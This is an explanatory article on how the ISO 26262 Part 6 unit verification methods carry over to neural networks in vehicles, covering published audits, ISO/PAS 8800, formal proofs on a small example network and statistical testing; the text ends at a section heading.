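# Which unit verification methods of ISO 26262 work on neural networks

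## The unit verification methods of ISO 26262 and how a network differs from ordinary code

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which means protection against hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. It adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for such systems. Car makers and their suppliers follow it when they develop brakes, steering and driver assistance. Part 6 of the standard's twelve parts covers software. Table 7 in Part 6 lists fourteen methods for verifying a software unit, the smallest piece of software that developers specify, implement and verify on its own. The methods range from talking through the code with colleagues to proving mathematically that it is correct.

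ISO drew up the list for code whose logic a person wrote. Many driver assistance functions now depend on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples, so safety engineers have to decide which of the fourteen methods still give useful information. Researchers were auditing the list for this purpose by 2018. ISO has since published a separate document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, but has not changed Table 7. The current edition of Part 6 is the second, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), which ISO confirmed in 2024 and has since marked for revision.

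### Part 6 and the V model

Part 6 arranges software development as a V. Going down the left arm, engineers specify the software safety requirements, design the architecture, then design and write each unit. Going up the right arm, they check that work by verifying the units, integrating them and testing the complete software in its target environment. In unit verification, the first step on the right arm, engineers compare each unit with its design and with the safety requirements that apply to it.

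Clause 9.4.2 names what this comparison has to show. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE* (2022), a handbook from a company that sells development tools, reproduces the six items:

- the unit meets the requirements on its design and implementation;
- the source code complies with its design specification;
- the unit complies with the specification of the interface between hardware and software;
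- engineers have reason to be confident that it contains no unintended functions or properties;
- the hardware has sufficient resources to run it;
- the unit implements the safety measures that earlier analyses called for.

*Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification for machine learning in the car industry, assumes that a safety-critical deep network will count as a software unit. On that assumption, it identifies code inspections and structural coverage (the share of statements and branches that the tests run) as practices that need special treatment. The assumption is reasonable, since a network has defined inputs and outputs and developers can test it separately from the rest of the car. If it holds, all six items apply to the network, including the one about unintended functions, which is hard to satisfy when nobody wrote down the network's function.

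### How the safety level sets the effort

How much verification a unit needs depends on its Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest). Engineers derive the level from the hazard and not from the software. For each hazardous event they estimate three things:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal);
- exposure, from E0 to E4, which is the probability that the car is in a situation where the malfunction could do harm, and not the probability of the malfunction itself;
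- controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D. Each one-step reduction in any class lowers the level by one step, through C, B and A to "QM" (quality management), where ordinary quality processes are enough. For example, if engineers rate a fault that makes a car brake hard for no reason as S3, E4 and C3, the software that could cause it falls under ASIL D. If they conclude that drivers can normally cope (C2), the software falls under ASIL C.

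The level does not set a permitted failure rate for the software. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe the underlying principle that developers who work with adequate rigour make the remaining risk from software failure acceptable. Developers of networks are used to measuring how often the network is wrong on a set of test images and trying to reduce that error rate. A detection rate of 99% may be useful to know, but it does not show which methods the team applied to the unit or what those methods found.

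### Table 7

Each method in the table below has a mark for each ASIL. "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means ISO makes no recommendation for or against. The last column briefly describes what engineers do.

| Entry | Method | A | B | C | D | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Walk-through | ++ | + | o | o | The author leads colleagues through the work |
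| 1b | Pair-programming | + | + | + | + | Two people write the unit together |
| 1c | Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | Reviewers examine the work by a set procedure |
| 1d | Semi-formal verification | + | + | ++ | ++ | Check a design in a notation with defined syntax, for example by simulation |
| 1e | Formal verification | o | o | + | + | Prove or refute a precise property mathematically |
| 1f | Control flow analysis | + | + | ++ | ++ | Trace the orders in which statements can run |
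| 1g | Data flow analysis | + | + | ++ | ++ | Trace where the program sets and uses each variable |
| 1h | Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Search the code or model for known fault patterns and breaches of guidelines |
| 1i | Static analyses based on abstract interpretation | + | + | + | + | Compute with sets that enclose all possible values |
| 1j | Requirements-based test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Run the unit on cases derived from its requirements |
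| 1k | Interface test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Check the data that the unit exchanges with others |
| 1l | Fault injection test | + | + | + | ++ | Corrupt variables, code or processor registers and observe the result |
| 1m | Resource usage evaluation | + | + | + | ++ | Determine running time and memory use |
| 1n | Back-to-back comparison test between model and code, if applicable | + | + | ++ | ++ | Give both the same inputs and compare the outputs |

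The numbering 1a, 1b, 1c marks the table's entries as alternatives, for which clause 4.3 of ISO's *Road vehicles* calls for an "appropriate combination" of methods. Engineers should prefer the methods with higher marks, and they must give a rationale for why their selection satisfies the requirement. A team that skips a "++" method is therefore not automatically in breach, but it must explain why the methods it chose are sufficient. Engineers may also choose methods that are not in the table, so any method invented for networks can be used in a Part 6 argument if the rationale is sound.

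At ASIL D, ten of the fourteen methods are marked "++". Walk-throughs are the only method whose mark falls as the level rises, because the stricter inspection replaces them. Formal verification and abstract interpretation are never marked higher than "+", even though only they can cover every input in a range at once. Most of the methods with the top mark rely on examining the unit's design or code, or on running it for a finite number of cases. This is reasonable for hand-written code, because a tester who has read a branch such as "if speed is above 30" knows that 31 and 35 take the same path, so a few well-chosen cases can represent many others.

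### When checking a model can replace checking the code

Engineers produce some automotive code through model-based development. They draw the unit as a block diagram, simulate it, and use a code generator to turn it into a language such as C. Erkkinen, in *How to Use Simulink for ISO 26262 Projects*, quotes the standard's position that tests can be run on the code, the model or both.

The standard sets conditions on relying on the model alone. In the text that Ansys reproduces, structural coverage measurements on the model can replace those on the source code if engineers show that the two are equivalent, with evidence that the model's coverage is representative of the code's. Under a footnote to Table 7, engineers may apply walk-throughs, pair-programming and inspections to the model if they have evidence that justifies confidence in the code generator.

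One way to provide such evidence is to qualify the code generator. Ansys applies the tool classification in Part 8 of the standard to a generator whose output nobody verifies. A malfunction could put an error into safety-related software, and later steps would be unlikely to catch it, so the tool falls into the class that needs the most confidence. For ASIL D, the standard highly recommends either validating such a tool, typically with a suite of tests, or developing it under a safety standard. Ansys argues that the back-to-back test is unnecessary with its own generator and simulator because both are qualified.

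LDRA's *Testing auto-generated code for safety-critical systems* emphasises checking the generated code. LDRA notes that clause 9.4.2 requires evidence that the source code complies with its design even when developers work from a model. In its example, generated code contains an "if" statement whose condition is always true, so part of the code can never run. LDRA also warns that optimising compilers may delete defensive code as unnecessary. Both companies sell what they recommend, Ansys a generator and LDRA test tools, and neither gives figures on how often generators go wrong. They agree that somebody has to show that the translation preserved the property, either by establishing trust in the translator or by examining its output.

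Numerical errors are a particular risk in translation because processors differ in word width. Erkkinen notes that small differences in floating-point results between platforms can accumulate, especially in feedback control, and he recommends rerunning the model's tests on the target processor. The standard's example of a back-to-back test refers only to comparing the results of non-floating-point operations. A neural network consists almost entirely of arithmetic, and developers usually train it in floating point.

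### What a neural network is

A neural network is a function built from many copies of one small calculation, called a neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called a bias:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

In many networks the neuron then outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Neurons that work side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the ReLU step, stacking layers would add nothing, because any number of them would reduce to a single weighted sum. The step makes the function a set of flat pieces joined at creases, and enough pieces can approximate very complicated shapes.

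Developers do not choose the weights of a real network by hand. They collect inputs together with the outputs they want, and define a loss L, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the desired ones. A training program then changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

w ← w − η·∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. The program repeats this step many times, and then the developers freeze the weights. The trained model is the resulting mathematical function, with its layers and final weights.

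One very small network will serve as the example throughout. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and computes

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The requirement is that y ≥ 0 for every permitted input, as it would be if y were an estimated distance. The first layer has two ReLU neurons without biases, one with weights 1 and 1, the other with weights 1 and −1. The output neuron subtracts the second result from the first and has no ReLU. The weights are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, not the result of training. For x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.25, the first neuron gives ReLU(0.75) = 0.75 and the second gives ReLU(0.25) = 0.25, so y = 0.5. The requirement holds at that point, but the calculation doesn't show whether it holds at the other points in the square of possible inputs.

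The example is simpler than real networks in two respects, and both correspond to obstacles that Salay and Czarnecki identify. First, its requirement fits on one line. The left arm of the V presupposes that engineers can specify completely what a component has to do, and nobody has managed this for recognising a pedestrian. People use training examples because they lack such a specification, but the examples do not replace it. A specification covers a possibly infinite set of inputs, while a training set is finite, may not represent the road, and tends to contain few of the rare situations where accidents happen.

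The second obstacle is that the weights of a large network are hard to interpret. With six weights, a reader can work out what each neuron contributes. A network of useful size may have millions, and none of them stands for a concept such as "leg" or "kerb" in the way that a named variable in a program can. Reading the surrounding code doesn't help much, because it consists mainly of loops that multiply, add and apply ReLU. The same code can detect pedestrians or lane markings, depending on which file of weights it loads.

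Part 6 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes the nominal performance of a system. But a network can overlook a pedestrian while computing its output correctly from its weights, on working hardware. A companion standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) deals with harm that occurs without a malfunction. According to Salay and Czarnecki, it relies on hazard analysis, the safety concept and vehicle tests, and adds no software development requirements like those in Part 6. An engineer who wants method-by-method guidance for the network as a piece of software therefore still has to use Table 7.

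### Four things a method can check

With hand-written code, the source text defines what the unit computes and is also what engineers compile. With a network, the definition and what engineers compile are separate objects, and there are others too. When someone claims to have "verified the network", it is often unclear which object they examined. In the example network, a negative y could originate in any of four places.

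An error can lie in the trained model. Suppose training had ended with a weight of 1.2 instead of 1 between x1 and the second neuron. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the output would be 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The function would be wrong, so even a correct program running on fault-free hardware would reproduce the error.

The **inference code** is the program that computes the trained model's output on the vehicle's hardware. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the correct network gives exactly 0, which only just satisfies the requirement y ≥ 0. If the conversion to low-precision numbers changed the first neuron's weight on x1 from 1 to 0.99, the code would give 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which violates the requirement. A proof that y ≥ 0 for the trained model would still be valid, but it would not apply to the code.

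*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a design that separates the network's code from its weights under DO-178C, the aviation counterpart to Part 6. A qualified generator produces the code for the network's calculations, while the trained weights and biases are stored in a separate binary file. When the system powers on, it verifies a checksum over that file before running the network. The checksum can show whether the weights have changed since the engineers released them, but not whether they were good. Because the generator is qualified, the team also omits low-level tests of the generated algorithm and separate verification of its control and data flow, much as Ansys proposes for cars.

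Part 6 has no category for network weights. Its closest equivalent is probably calibration data, the values that adapt one piece of software to different applications. Annex C requires evidence that these data meet their requirements at the necessary ASIL. The comparison only partly fits, because weights make up nearly the whole function instead of adjusting one that somebody has already designed.

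Inference code is ordinary software, but it can still be hard for ordinary tools to analyse. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tried eight automated software verifiers on 912 examples of neural network code and found that the tools often returned incorrect results.

None of the methods in Table 7 examines the training data or the training process. Suppose the developers had collected no examples with x2 close to 0, where the example network comes closest to violating its requirement. The training program could then run without a bug and still produce bad weights. The table does list data flow analysis, but that method concerns variables inside a program rather than images in a training set. In aviation, EASA, the European Union's safety agency, and the company Daedalean have extended the V-model into a W-shaped process,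 which adds steps for managing the data and verifying the learning. The process also treats the trained model separately from the "inference model" that engineers later implement, integrate and verify.

A network's weights are stored in memory, which can fail. If a fault flipped the sign of the output neuron's first weight from 1 to −1, the inputs 0.5 and 0.25 would produce −0.75 − 0.25 = −1 instead of 0.5. The trained model and the source code would still be correct. Most of the methods in Table 7 would miss such an error, since they examine the design or the program as written. Fault injection does cover hardware faults, and in a footnote to the method ISO lists processor registers among the things that engineers may corrupt.

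## The view that each method can be kept or adapted

One view of Table 7 is that engineers should keep or adapt each method, because a team can often serve a method's purpose by other means. A walk-through, for example, gives colleagues a chance to notice mistakes in the author's reasoning. On this view, if nobody can read a network's weights, the team should look for another way to expose faulty reasoning before dropping the method or giving up the network.

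ISO 26262 partly supports this view. It allows justified substitutes for the methods in Table 7, and walk-throughs of a model instead of code, so ISO accepts that a method can still serve its purpose when engineers change what they do or examine. The methods also serve only a few purposes, none of which depends on a person having written the logic. Salay and Czarnecki sort the methods of Part 6 by how they deal with faults: good practice prevents them, verification and testing find them so that developers can repair them, and fault tolerance stops the remaining ones from causing failures.

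Part 6 also fits some other kinds of software badly. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that Part 6's techniques favour languages such as C and Java, in which a program is a series of commands. This makes it hard to accept programs written in other mature styles, such as functional and logic programming. A poor fit may therefore mean only that ISO worded a technique too narrowly.

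### The 2017 audit

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to units and the rest to the software architecture. They sorted the unit-level techniques into three categories:

- "Ok" means that engineers can use the technique unchanged on a learned component. Most of these techniques treat the unit as a black box, so it doesn't matter how developers built it. One is boundary value analysis, which places test inputs at the edges of the permitted range. Fault injection is in this category too, since testers can break links between neurons or change weights at random.
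- "Adapt" means that the technique needs some modification. Walk-throughs are here because people cannot follow a network's reasoning directly.
- "N/A" means that the technique is fundamentally about code. The rule against using one variable name for several things has no counterpart in a trained model.

About 40% of the techniques were rated "N/A", and the share was much the same for all techniques as for only those that ISO recommends. A significant share of the highly recommended ("++") techniques could be used unchanged, but most of these had that rating at the lower ASILs, so the standard carries over least well at the higher ASILs, where the hazards are worst.

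The 40% figure is weaker evidence about verification than it seems. According to the breakdown Salay and Czarnecki published a year later, the 34 unit-level techniques consist of four design notations, ten design principles, eight verification methods, five kinds of test, four ways of deriving test cases and three coverage metrics. The ten design principles, which include "limited use of pointers" and "no recursions", apply poorly to learned components, according to the same report. Forty per cent of 34 is about fourteen, so if the 2017 audit rejected all ten design principles, it rejected only about four of the other 24 techniques, which include the thirteen verification and test methods.

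Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO define its requirements by a technique's intent and maturity. For example, the rule about variable names exists to prevent confusion that could hide a bug, so ISO could ask for "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and let developers choose among them. The maturity condition means that a substitute would have to be accepted already, and in 2018 Salay and Czarnecki wrote that most best practices in machine learning had yet to reach consensus. Read strictly, the proposal would have allowed few substitutes at that time.

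They also advise ISO not to encourage "end-to-end" learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Such a network replaces separate components for lane detection and path planning, so there is no longer a unit in the usual sense. Engineers might find parts inside it that seem to have distinct functions, but those parts emerge from training and can change arbitrarily when developers retrain on slightly different data. An end-to-end network can also need exponentially more training data than a design divided into components. The audit's ratings apply only when developers use learning just inside units and connect the units with ordinary code, so they don't cover a car that drives end to end.

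### The 2018 assessment

Salay and Czarnecki went through Part 6 again in 2018, requirement by requirement. They counted 83 methods. The eight extra ones match the eight topics for coding guidelines, which the earlier count seems to have left out. They also estimated how much damage each of their two obstacles does, the obstacles being incomplete specifications and models that people cannot interpret. For each ASIL *a*, they computed

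S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over the methods *m* of one type. R is 2 if ISO highly recommends the method at that level, 1 if ISO recommends it and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if engineers can still use the method despite the obstacle, and 0 if they cannot. S is thus the share of methods that survive, with the highly recommended ones counting double. If a team lost only the back-to-back test from the five kinds of unit test, for instance, the score at ASIL D would be 8/10 = 0.8, because all five have "++" there. Averaged over the four ASILs, the results were:

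| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification exists, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

When people cannot see how a unit works, almost all testing methods can still be used, but about three quarters of verification methods cannot. When the specification is missing, about half of the methods in each group are lost. Each row of the table covers one of these obstacles alone, but a network that detects pedestrians faces both. The table has no score for that case, which can be no higher than the lower score in each column.

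The verdicts on individual methods are more useful than the scores. In the table below, a "partial specification" precisely states part of what the unit must do, such as a rule that nothing over a certain height is a pedestrian.

| Method in the 2011 edition | Verdict of Salay and Czarnecki for a learned component |
|---|---|
| Walk-through, inspection | Usable only if people can interpret the model |
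| Semi-formal verification | Search efficiently for inputs that produce a wrong output |
| Formal verification | Prove that the trained model satisfies the partial specification |
| Control flow and data flow analysis | Specific to code, though engineers may be able to extract similar structures from a model |
| Static code analysis | Check properties of the model, or have it explain its outputs |
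| Semantic code analysis | Translate the model into an equivalent form that existing tools can analyse |
| Requirements-based test | Usable as far as the partial specification reaches |
| Interface test | Directly applicable |
| Fault injection test | Applicable, but what testers corrupt depends on the type of model |
| Resource usage test | Directly applicable |
| Back-to-back test | Not applicable |

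The paper gives no reason for the last verdict. The authors may have considered the trained model to be the implementation, which would leave nothing to compare it with. But teams now often convert a trained model into separate inference code.

Salay and Czarnecki add requirements where adaptation leaves a gap. Developers should first ask whether they need machine learning. For example, a program can detect any obstacle within ten metres using radar or lidar, and if that is enough for safety, they should write the program instead of training a model. If they do need a learned component, they should choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job. They should also analyse why each test passed or failed, because a network that gives the right answer for the wrong reason has a kind of unintended function.

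### Interface tests and resource usage evaluation

The two tests that Salay and Czarnecki call directly applicable require neither a specification of the network's task nor an understanding of its weights. The example network's inputs must lie between 0 and 1, so in an interface test, a tester can send 0, 1, 1.2 and a missing value, and check that the unit accepts or rejects each one as the interface specification requires. A tester can use the same approach for a camera image, which must have the right dimensions and number format and arrive with the right timing.

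Resource usage evaluation may even be easier for a network than for ordinary code. The example network performs six multiplications, three additions and two ReLU steps for any input, while a hand-written program with branches and loops may be slow only for a few unusual inputs that testers have to find. Caches, shared processors and the ordinary code around a network can still make the timing vary. For example, many object detectors merge overlapping detections after the network has run, which takes longer in a crowded scene.

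The verdict on both methods is sound, but they check the inference code and the hardware rather than the trained model. A correctly formatted image of a snowstorm passes the interface test even if the training data contained no snow. Similarly, a network runs just as fast with bad weights as with good ones.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

Both audits assessed the 2011 first edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, which ISO has since withdrawn. That edition listed eight verification methods in one table and five kinds of unit test in another. The current Table 7 combines the two lists, replaces semantic code analysis with abstract interpretation, and adds pair-programming, which neither audit rated. The other twelve entries are largely the same, so most of the verdicts still refer to methods in the current standard. Abstract interpretation is the exception,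 because Salay and Czarnecki discussed translating a model into another form rather than computing with sets of values.

Salay and colleagues made the ratings themselves. The 2017 paper has three authors, two of whom wrote the 2018 report, and neither document describes a second, independent group of raters. They published their data, so others can dispute the rating of each technique. The standard deviations of the 2018 scores are at most 0.03, but this only shows that the four ASILs give similar results, not that another engineer would have given the same ratings.

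The criterion is also loose. A technique belongs under "Adapt" if engineers can use it after changing it "in some way", and almost anything qualifies with enough changes. Walk-throughs count as adaptable even though the adaptation depends on research into interpretability that had not yet succeeded. Salay and Czarnecki call the verification requirement "generally applicable" but highly reliant on solving that problem, and their own score if nobody solves it is 0.26. The ratings also cover machine learning in general. A decision tree has branches that an engineer can trace, so a favourable rating for control flow analysis may be right for a tree but wrong for a neural network.

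An adapted method can share only its name with the original. Salay and Czarnecki cite a solver that checks whether a deep network has a stated property as an example of static code analysis. Most engineers would call that formal verification. The label matters because static code analysis has higher marks in Table 7 than formal verification. ISO gave static analysis those marks as a method for examining code, and neither audit shows that a solver for networks deserves them.

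Requirements-based testing raises a related question of what counts as a pass. Salay and Czarnecki observe that under Part 6 every failure on the test set is serious, at any ASIL, and needs careful assessment. Engineers accept a very low failure rate in hardware because they cannot eliminate random faults, but programmers can correct a software error on any input they know about. Developers of neural networks, however, normally expect some errors on the test set. Elsewhere in their report, Salay and Czarnecki set the weaker goal of reducing the error rate to a level that depends on the ASIL. A team can therefore keep the test procedure but end up with a different standard for passing.

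The audits' "applicable" ratings are informed opinions about which methods make sense for a learned component. They are a good starting point for choosing what to try, but they don't establish that a method is effective, because neither audit applied the methods to a network with known faults and counted how many each one found.

### How standards bodies took up the approach

The same exercise has since appeared in a technical report, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469), which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published jointly on 8 January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged under the same title in 2024. Annex A has nineteen tables that comment on the use for AI of each software technique in IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard behind ISO 26262. The report's 2023 final draft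 presents the annex as an example of extending the existing catalogue of measures. It also notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

The most common comment is that a technique is "applicable to AI technology elements as well". This comment is given for interface testing, worst-case execution time analysis and checks of response time and memory, in agreement with the 2018 verdicts. For many other techniques, the annex distinguishes elements that do not depend on the application, such as a software library for graphics processors, from those that do, such as the trained model. Coding standards work for the libraries but are "very difficult" for the models. Control flow analysis, data flow analysis, inspections and walk-throughs apply to the libraries and to the code that describes the model, though they reveal less than in traditional code. Formal proof is possible to some extent,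 but hardly for a whole AI application.

In a few places the annex restates a technique in terms of its purpose, as Salay and colleagues had proposed. For example, IEC 61508-3 recommends limiting the size of software modules, which engineers usually measure in lines of code. For a network, the annex suggests limiting the number of nodes, connections or layers.

Annex A gives no general criterion for its ratings, and some are puzzling. It rates stateless software design "not appropriate" for AI without giving a reason, although many networks, including the small example used here, keep no memory from one input to the next.

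The annex also has a narrower scope than its tables suggest, because a note restricts it to the first of the three classes into which TR 5469 divides AI technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing safety standards, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the C++ libraries beneath a network belong in Class I, while deep learning models more likely belong in Class II or III. Its automotive example places a network that interprets camera images in Class II. So when Annex A lists a technique as applicable, this mostly concerns the inference code. For learned models, the main text describes many existing techniques as "not efficiently applicable or even not effective at all", because the structure of a trained model does not correspond to the structure of the problem in the way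 that a program's does.

A technical report only informs its readers, but ISO and IEC are now preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that will contain requirements. They began with a single document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, but ended that project on 6 May 2024 and split the work into requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for the first part, that part is for use "in conjunction with applicable functional safety standards", so a car maker would apply it alongside ISO 26262. The part with examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

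ISO is also revising Part 6 itself. Work on the third edition began on 21 October 2024, and ISO lists it as a working draft, the stage before a committee draft. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes, reached a second working draft, and comments on that draft closed on 3 March 2026. ISO's entries for the two documents don't describe any changes for machine learning. The only description comes from UL, a company that sells safety services. Its *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* reports that the new edition will tailor Part 6 to machine learning, extend Annex C to cover the configuration of learned components, and add guidelines for handling training data. UL does not expect publication before 2027, and it could well be later because several drafting stages remain.

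## The views that properties should be proved, or that a monitor should contain the network

Salay and Czarnecki went through Part 6 method by method, while other researchers and engineers focus most of their effort on one approach. Some choose formal verification because they consider a trained network easier to reason about than most programs. Others expect little from any check inside the unit and rely on good data, statistical testing and a monitor. The monitor is a simpler component that engineers verify conventionally and that can override the network's output.

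### Why a network can be easier to reason about than code

Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, trace the difficulty of proving programs correct to Rice's theorem, which implies that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. Every tool therefore needs a person's help, handles only some programs, or sometimes fails to confirm a correct one. In practice, loops and pointers cause much of the difficulty. A loop can run any number of times, so a person has to supply a statement that stays true on every pass, or the tool has to approximate. Two pointers can refer to the same memory, so a write through one changes what the program reads through the other.

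The trained model of a feed-forward network has neither loops nor pointers, although its inference code usually has both. Values pass through the layers in a fixed order. With ReLU, the calculation varies only in which neurons have a positive weighted sum, so a network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ cases. In each case, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Because the number of cases is finite, a tool with enough time can always prove or refute a requirement such as y ≥ 0. However, the problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

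The small example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) with inputs between 0 and 1, shows the appeal. The sum x1 + x2 is never negative, so the first neuron always outputs x1 + x2. Only the second neuron leaves two cases:

- if x1 ≥ x2, it outputs x1 − x2, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0;
- if x1 < x2, it outputs 0, so y = x1 + x2, which is also at least 0.

These two lines prove the property for every point in the square, which no number of tests can do. Suppose training had left a weight of 1.02 instead of 1 between x1 and the second neuron. When that neuron is active, y = 2·x2 − 0.02·x1, which is negative wherever x2 is less than a hundredth of x1. This region takes up 0.5% of the square, and 100 random tests would all miss it about 61% of the time. A tester who tried the corner x1 = 1, x2 = 0 would find the error, but with a thousand inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰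 corners, too many to test.

### Which properties engineers can try to prove

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), whose second part has the number 24029-2, sets out a procedure for using formal methods on networks in any industry. Engineers define the network as a mathematical model and the requirement as a mathematical statement. They then run a formal method, which ends in a proof, a counterexample (an input that violates the requirement) or no conclusion. ISO/IEC describes four kinds of property:

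| Property | What engineers try to show | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The output stays the same for every input in a region | Decisions, such as classifying an object |
| Sensitivity | The output varies by no more than a set threshold over a region | Estimating a number, such as a distance |
| Relevance | The inputs influence the output in the expected order of importance; for a vehicle, the pixels showing its wheels might matter most | Tasks that people can also do |
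| Reachability | Over many steps, the system never enters a stated set of bad states, or does reach a desired one | Control, such as avoiding collisions |

The requirement y ≥ 0 is closest to sensitivity, because ISO/IEC also uses sensitivity analysis to check whether a network's output stays bounded. Relevance is the least like a proof, because ISO/IEC accepts that experts may disagree about the right order and suggests they could vote.

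These properties can be local or global. A local property covers inputs close to one sample. For example, engineers might prove that a network still recognises the car in a particular photograph after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Such a property is easy to state, but its proof applies only to that photograph. A global property covers every possible input and is easiest to state when each input has its own meaning, such as the speed of an approaching aircraft. Global properties are hard to state for camera images because a single pixel has no such meaning.

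ISO/IEC considers formal methods applicable to all types of neural network, including recurrent networks, which keep an internal state as they process a sequence, and transformers, whose self-attention layers are the hardest part to verify. Engineers must describe the permitted inputs by clearly defined attributes with bounds, and they should not demand stability from a chaotic system. For reachability, they also need a model of the environment. ISO/IEC warns that formal methods can scale badly, so a team can try them on any network but may not get an answer. The team also has to work out for itself which properties would make its car safe.

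### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work

Engineers who distrust checks inside the unit can turn to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems, and the SOTIF standard to their "functional insufficiencies", such as a network's failure to recognise an unusual object. ISO considers AI too varied and fast-moving for detailed requirements, so each project has to build its own assurance argument, a case backed by evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

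Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that ISO/PAS 8800 covers both the AI model, meaning the trained network with its weights, and the AI system that contains it. ISO 26262 covers any component that only prepares the network's input or processes its output, even if that component sits inside the AI system. It also covers the complete vehicle function and all its other parts.

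ISO 26262 also still covers some faults of the AI system. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI, lists ISO's requirement that teams follow ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults", which presumably include ordinary programming errors. If so, Table 7 still applies to the inference code, while ISO/PAS 8800 governs the trained model. The two documents overlap, though, because ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex that tailors Part 6 to machine learning and another on identifying software units in systems with neural networks. Both annexes are informative, meaning they give guidance but set no requirements.

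ISO/PAS 8800 can also matter where Table 7 does not apply. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the perception software mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, the car may offer the function where it cannot steer safely. Abbaspour and colleagues rate this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM, so Part 6 would not call for any of the fourteen methods even though people could still be hurt. They therefore want a SOTIF analysis of every perception component that uses AI, followed by ISO/PAS 8800 if the analysis finds a hazard.

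The document may soon change. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, and on 7 October registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define the terms for a series of standards. ISO plans to put the general requirements in a second part. Since June, it has also been working on a technical report on applying the current document to automotive cases.

### What ISO asks of AI verification

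Under ISO/PAS 8800, a team has to show that the AI system meets its safety requirements, and give reasons for confidence that it has no unintended functions or properties. Part 6 makes almost the same demand of a software unit. According to Hawkins, the team must also:

- test the AI components on their own where possible, and then the integrated system;
- state for each test case what counts as a pass or a failure;
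- test the requirements adequately across the specified input space;
- derive test cases by best practice, including a suitable combination of the techniques in Clause 9 of Part 6, such as boundary value analysis.

A team that moves to ISO/PAS 8800 therefore still takes part of its test method from ISO 26262. The larger change is the shift of focus from the implementation to "the data and tooling" that *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes. Teams must look for gaps in their datasets that could lead to unsafe behaviour, and trace dataset requirements to safety requirements. Reviewers check this traceability when they verify a dataset, as *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains.

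Hawkins works through the process for a network that detects stop signs. One safety requirement is that the network correctly detects a sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. Hawkins combines this with limits on false detections and position errors into a single score, the mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare. The images come from German roads, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have. It also adds synthetic images of heavy rain because the collection has too few real ones. People who took no part in developing the model then assemble a separate dataset for verification.

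A requirement of this kind allows some wrong frames, so it matters a great deal how many. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this number is already known. To get it, someone must first break down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and according to the paper, nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under limited conditions.

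Low rates also take a lot of driving to demonstrate. Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of a target. To show with 95% confidence that a car meets it, a team would need to drive about three million kilometres without an event, because a car with exactly the target rate has a 5% (e⁻³) chance of doing so. Retraining changes the network, so the team would then have to justify reusing the old evidence or collect more.

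### A monitor for a battery charge estimator

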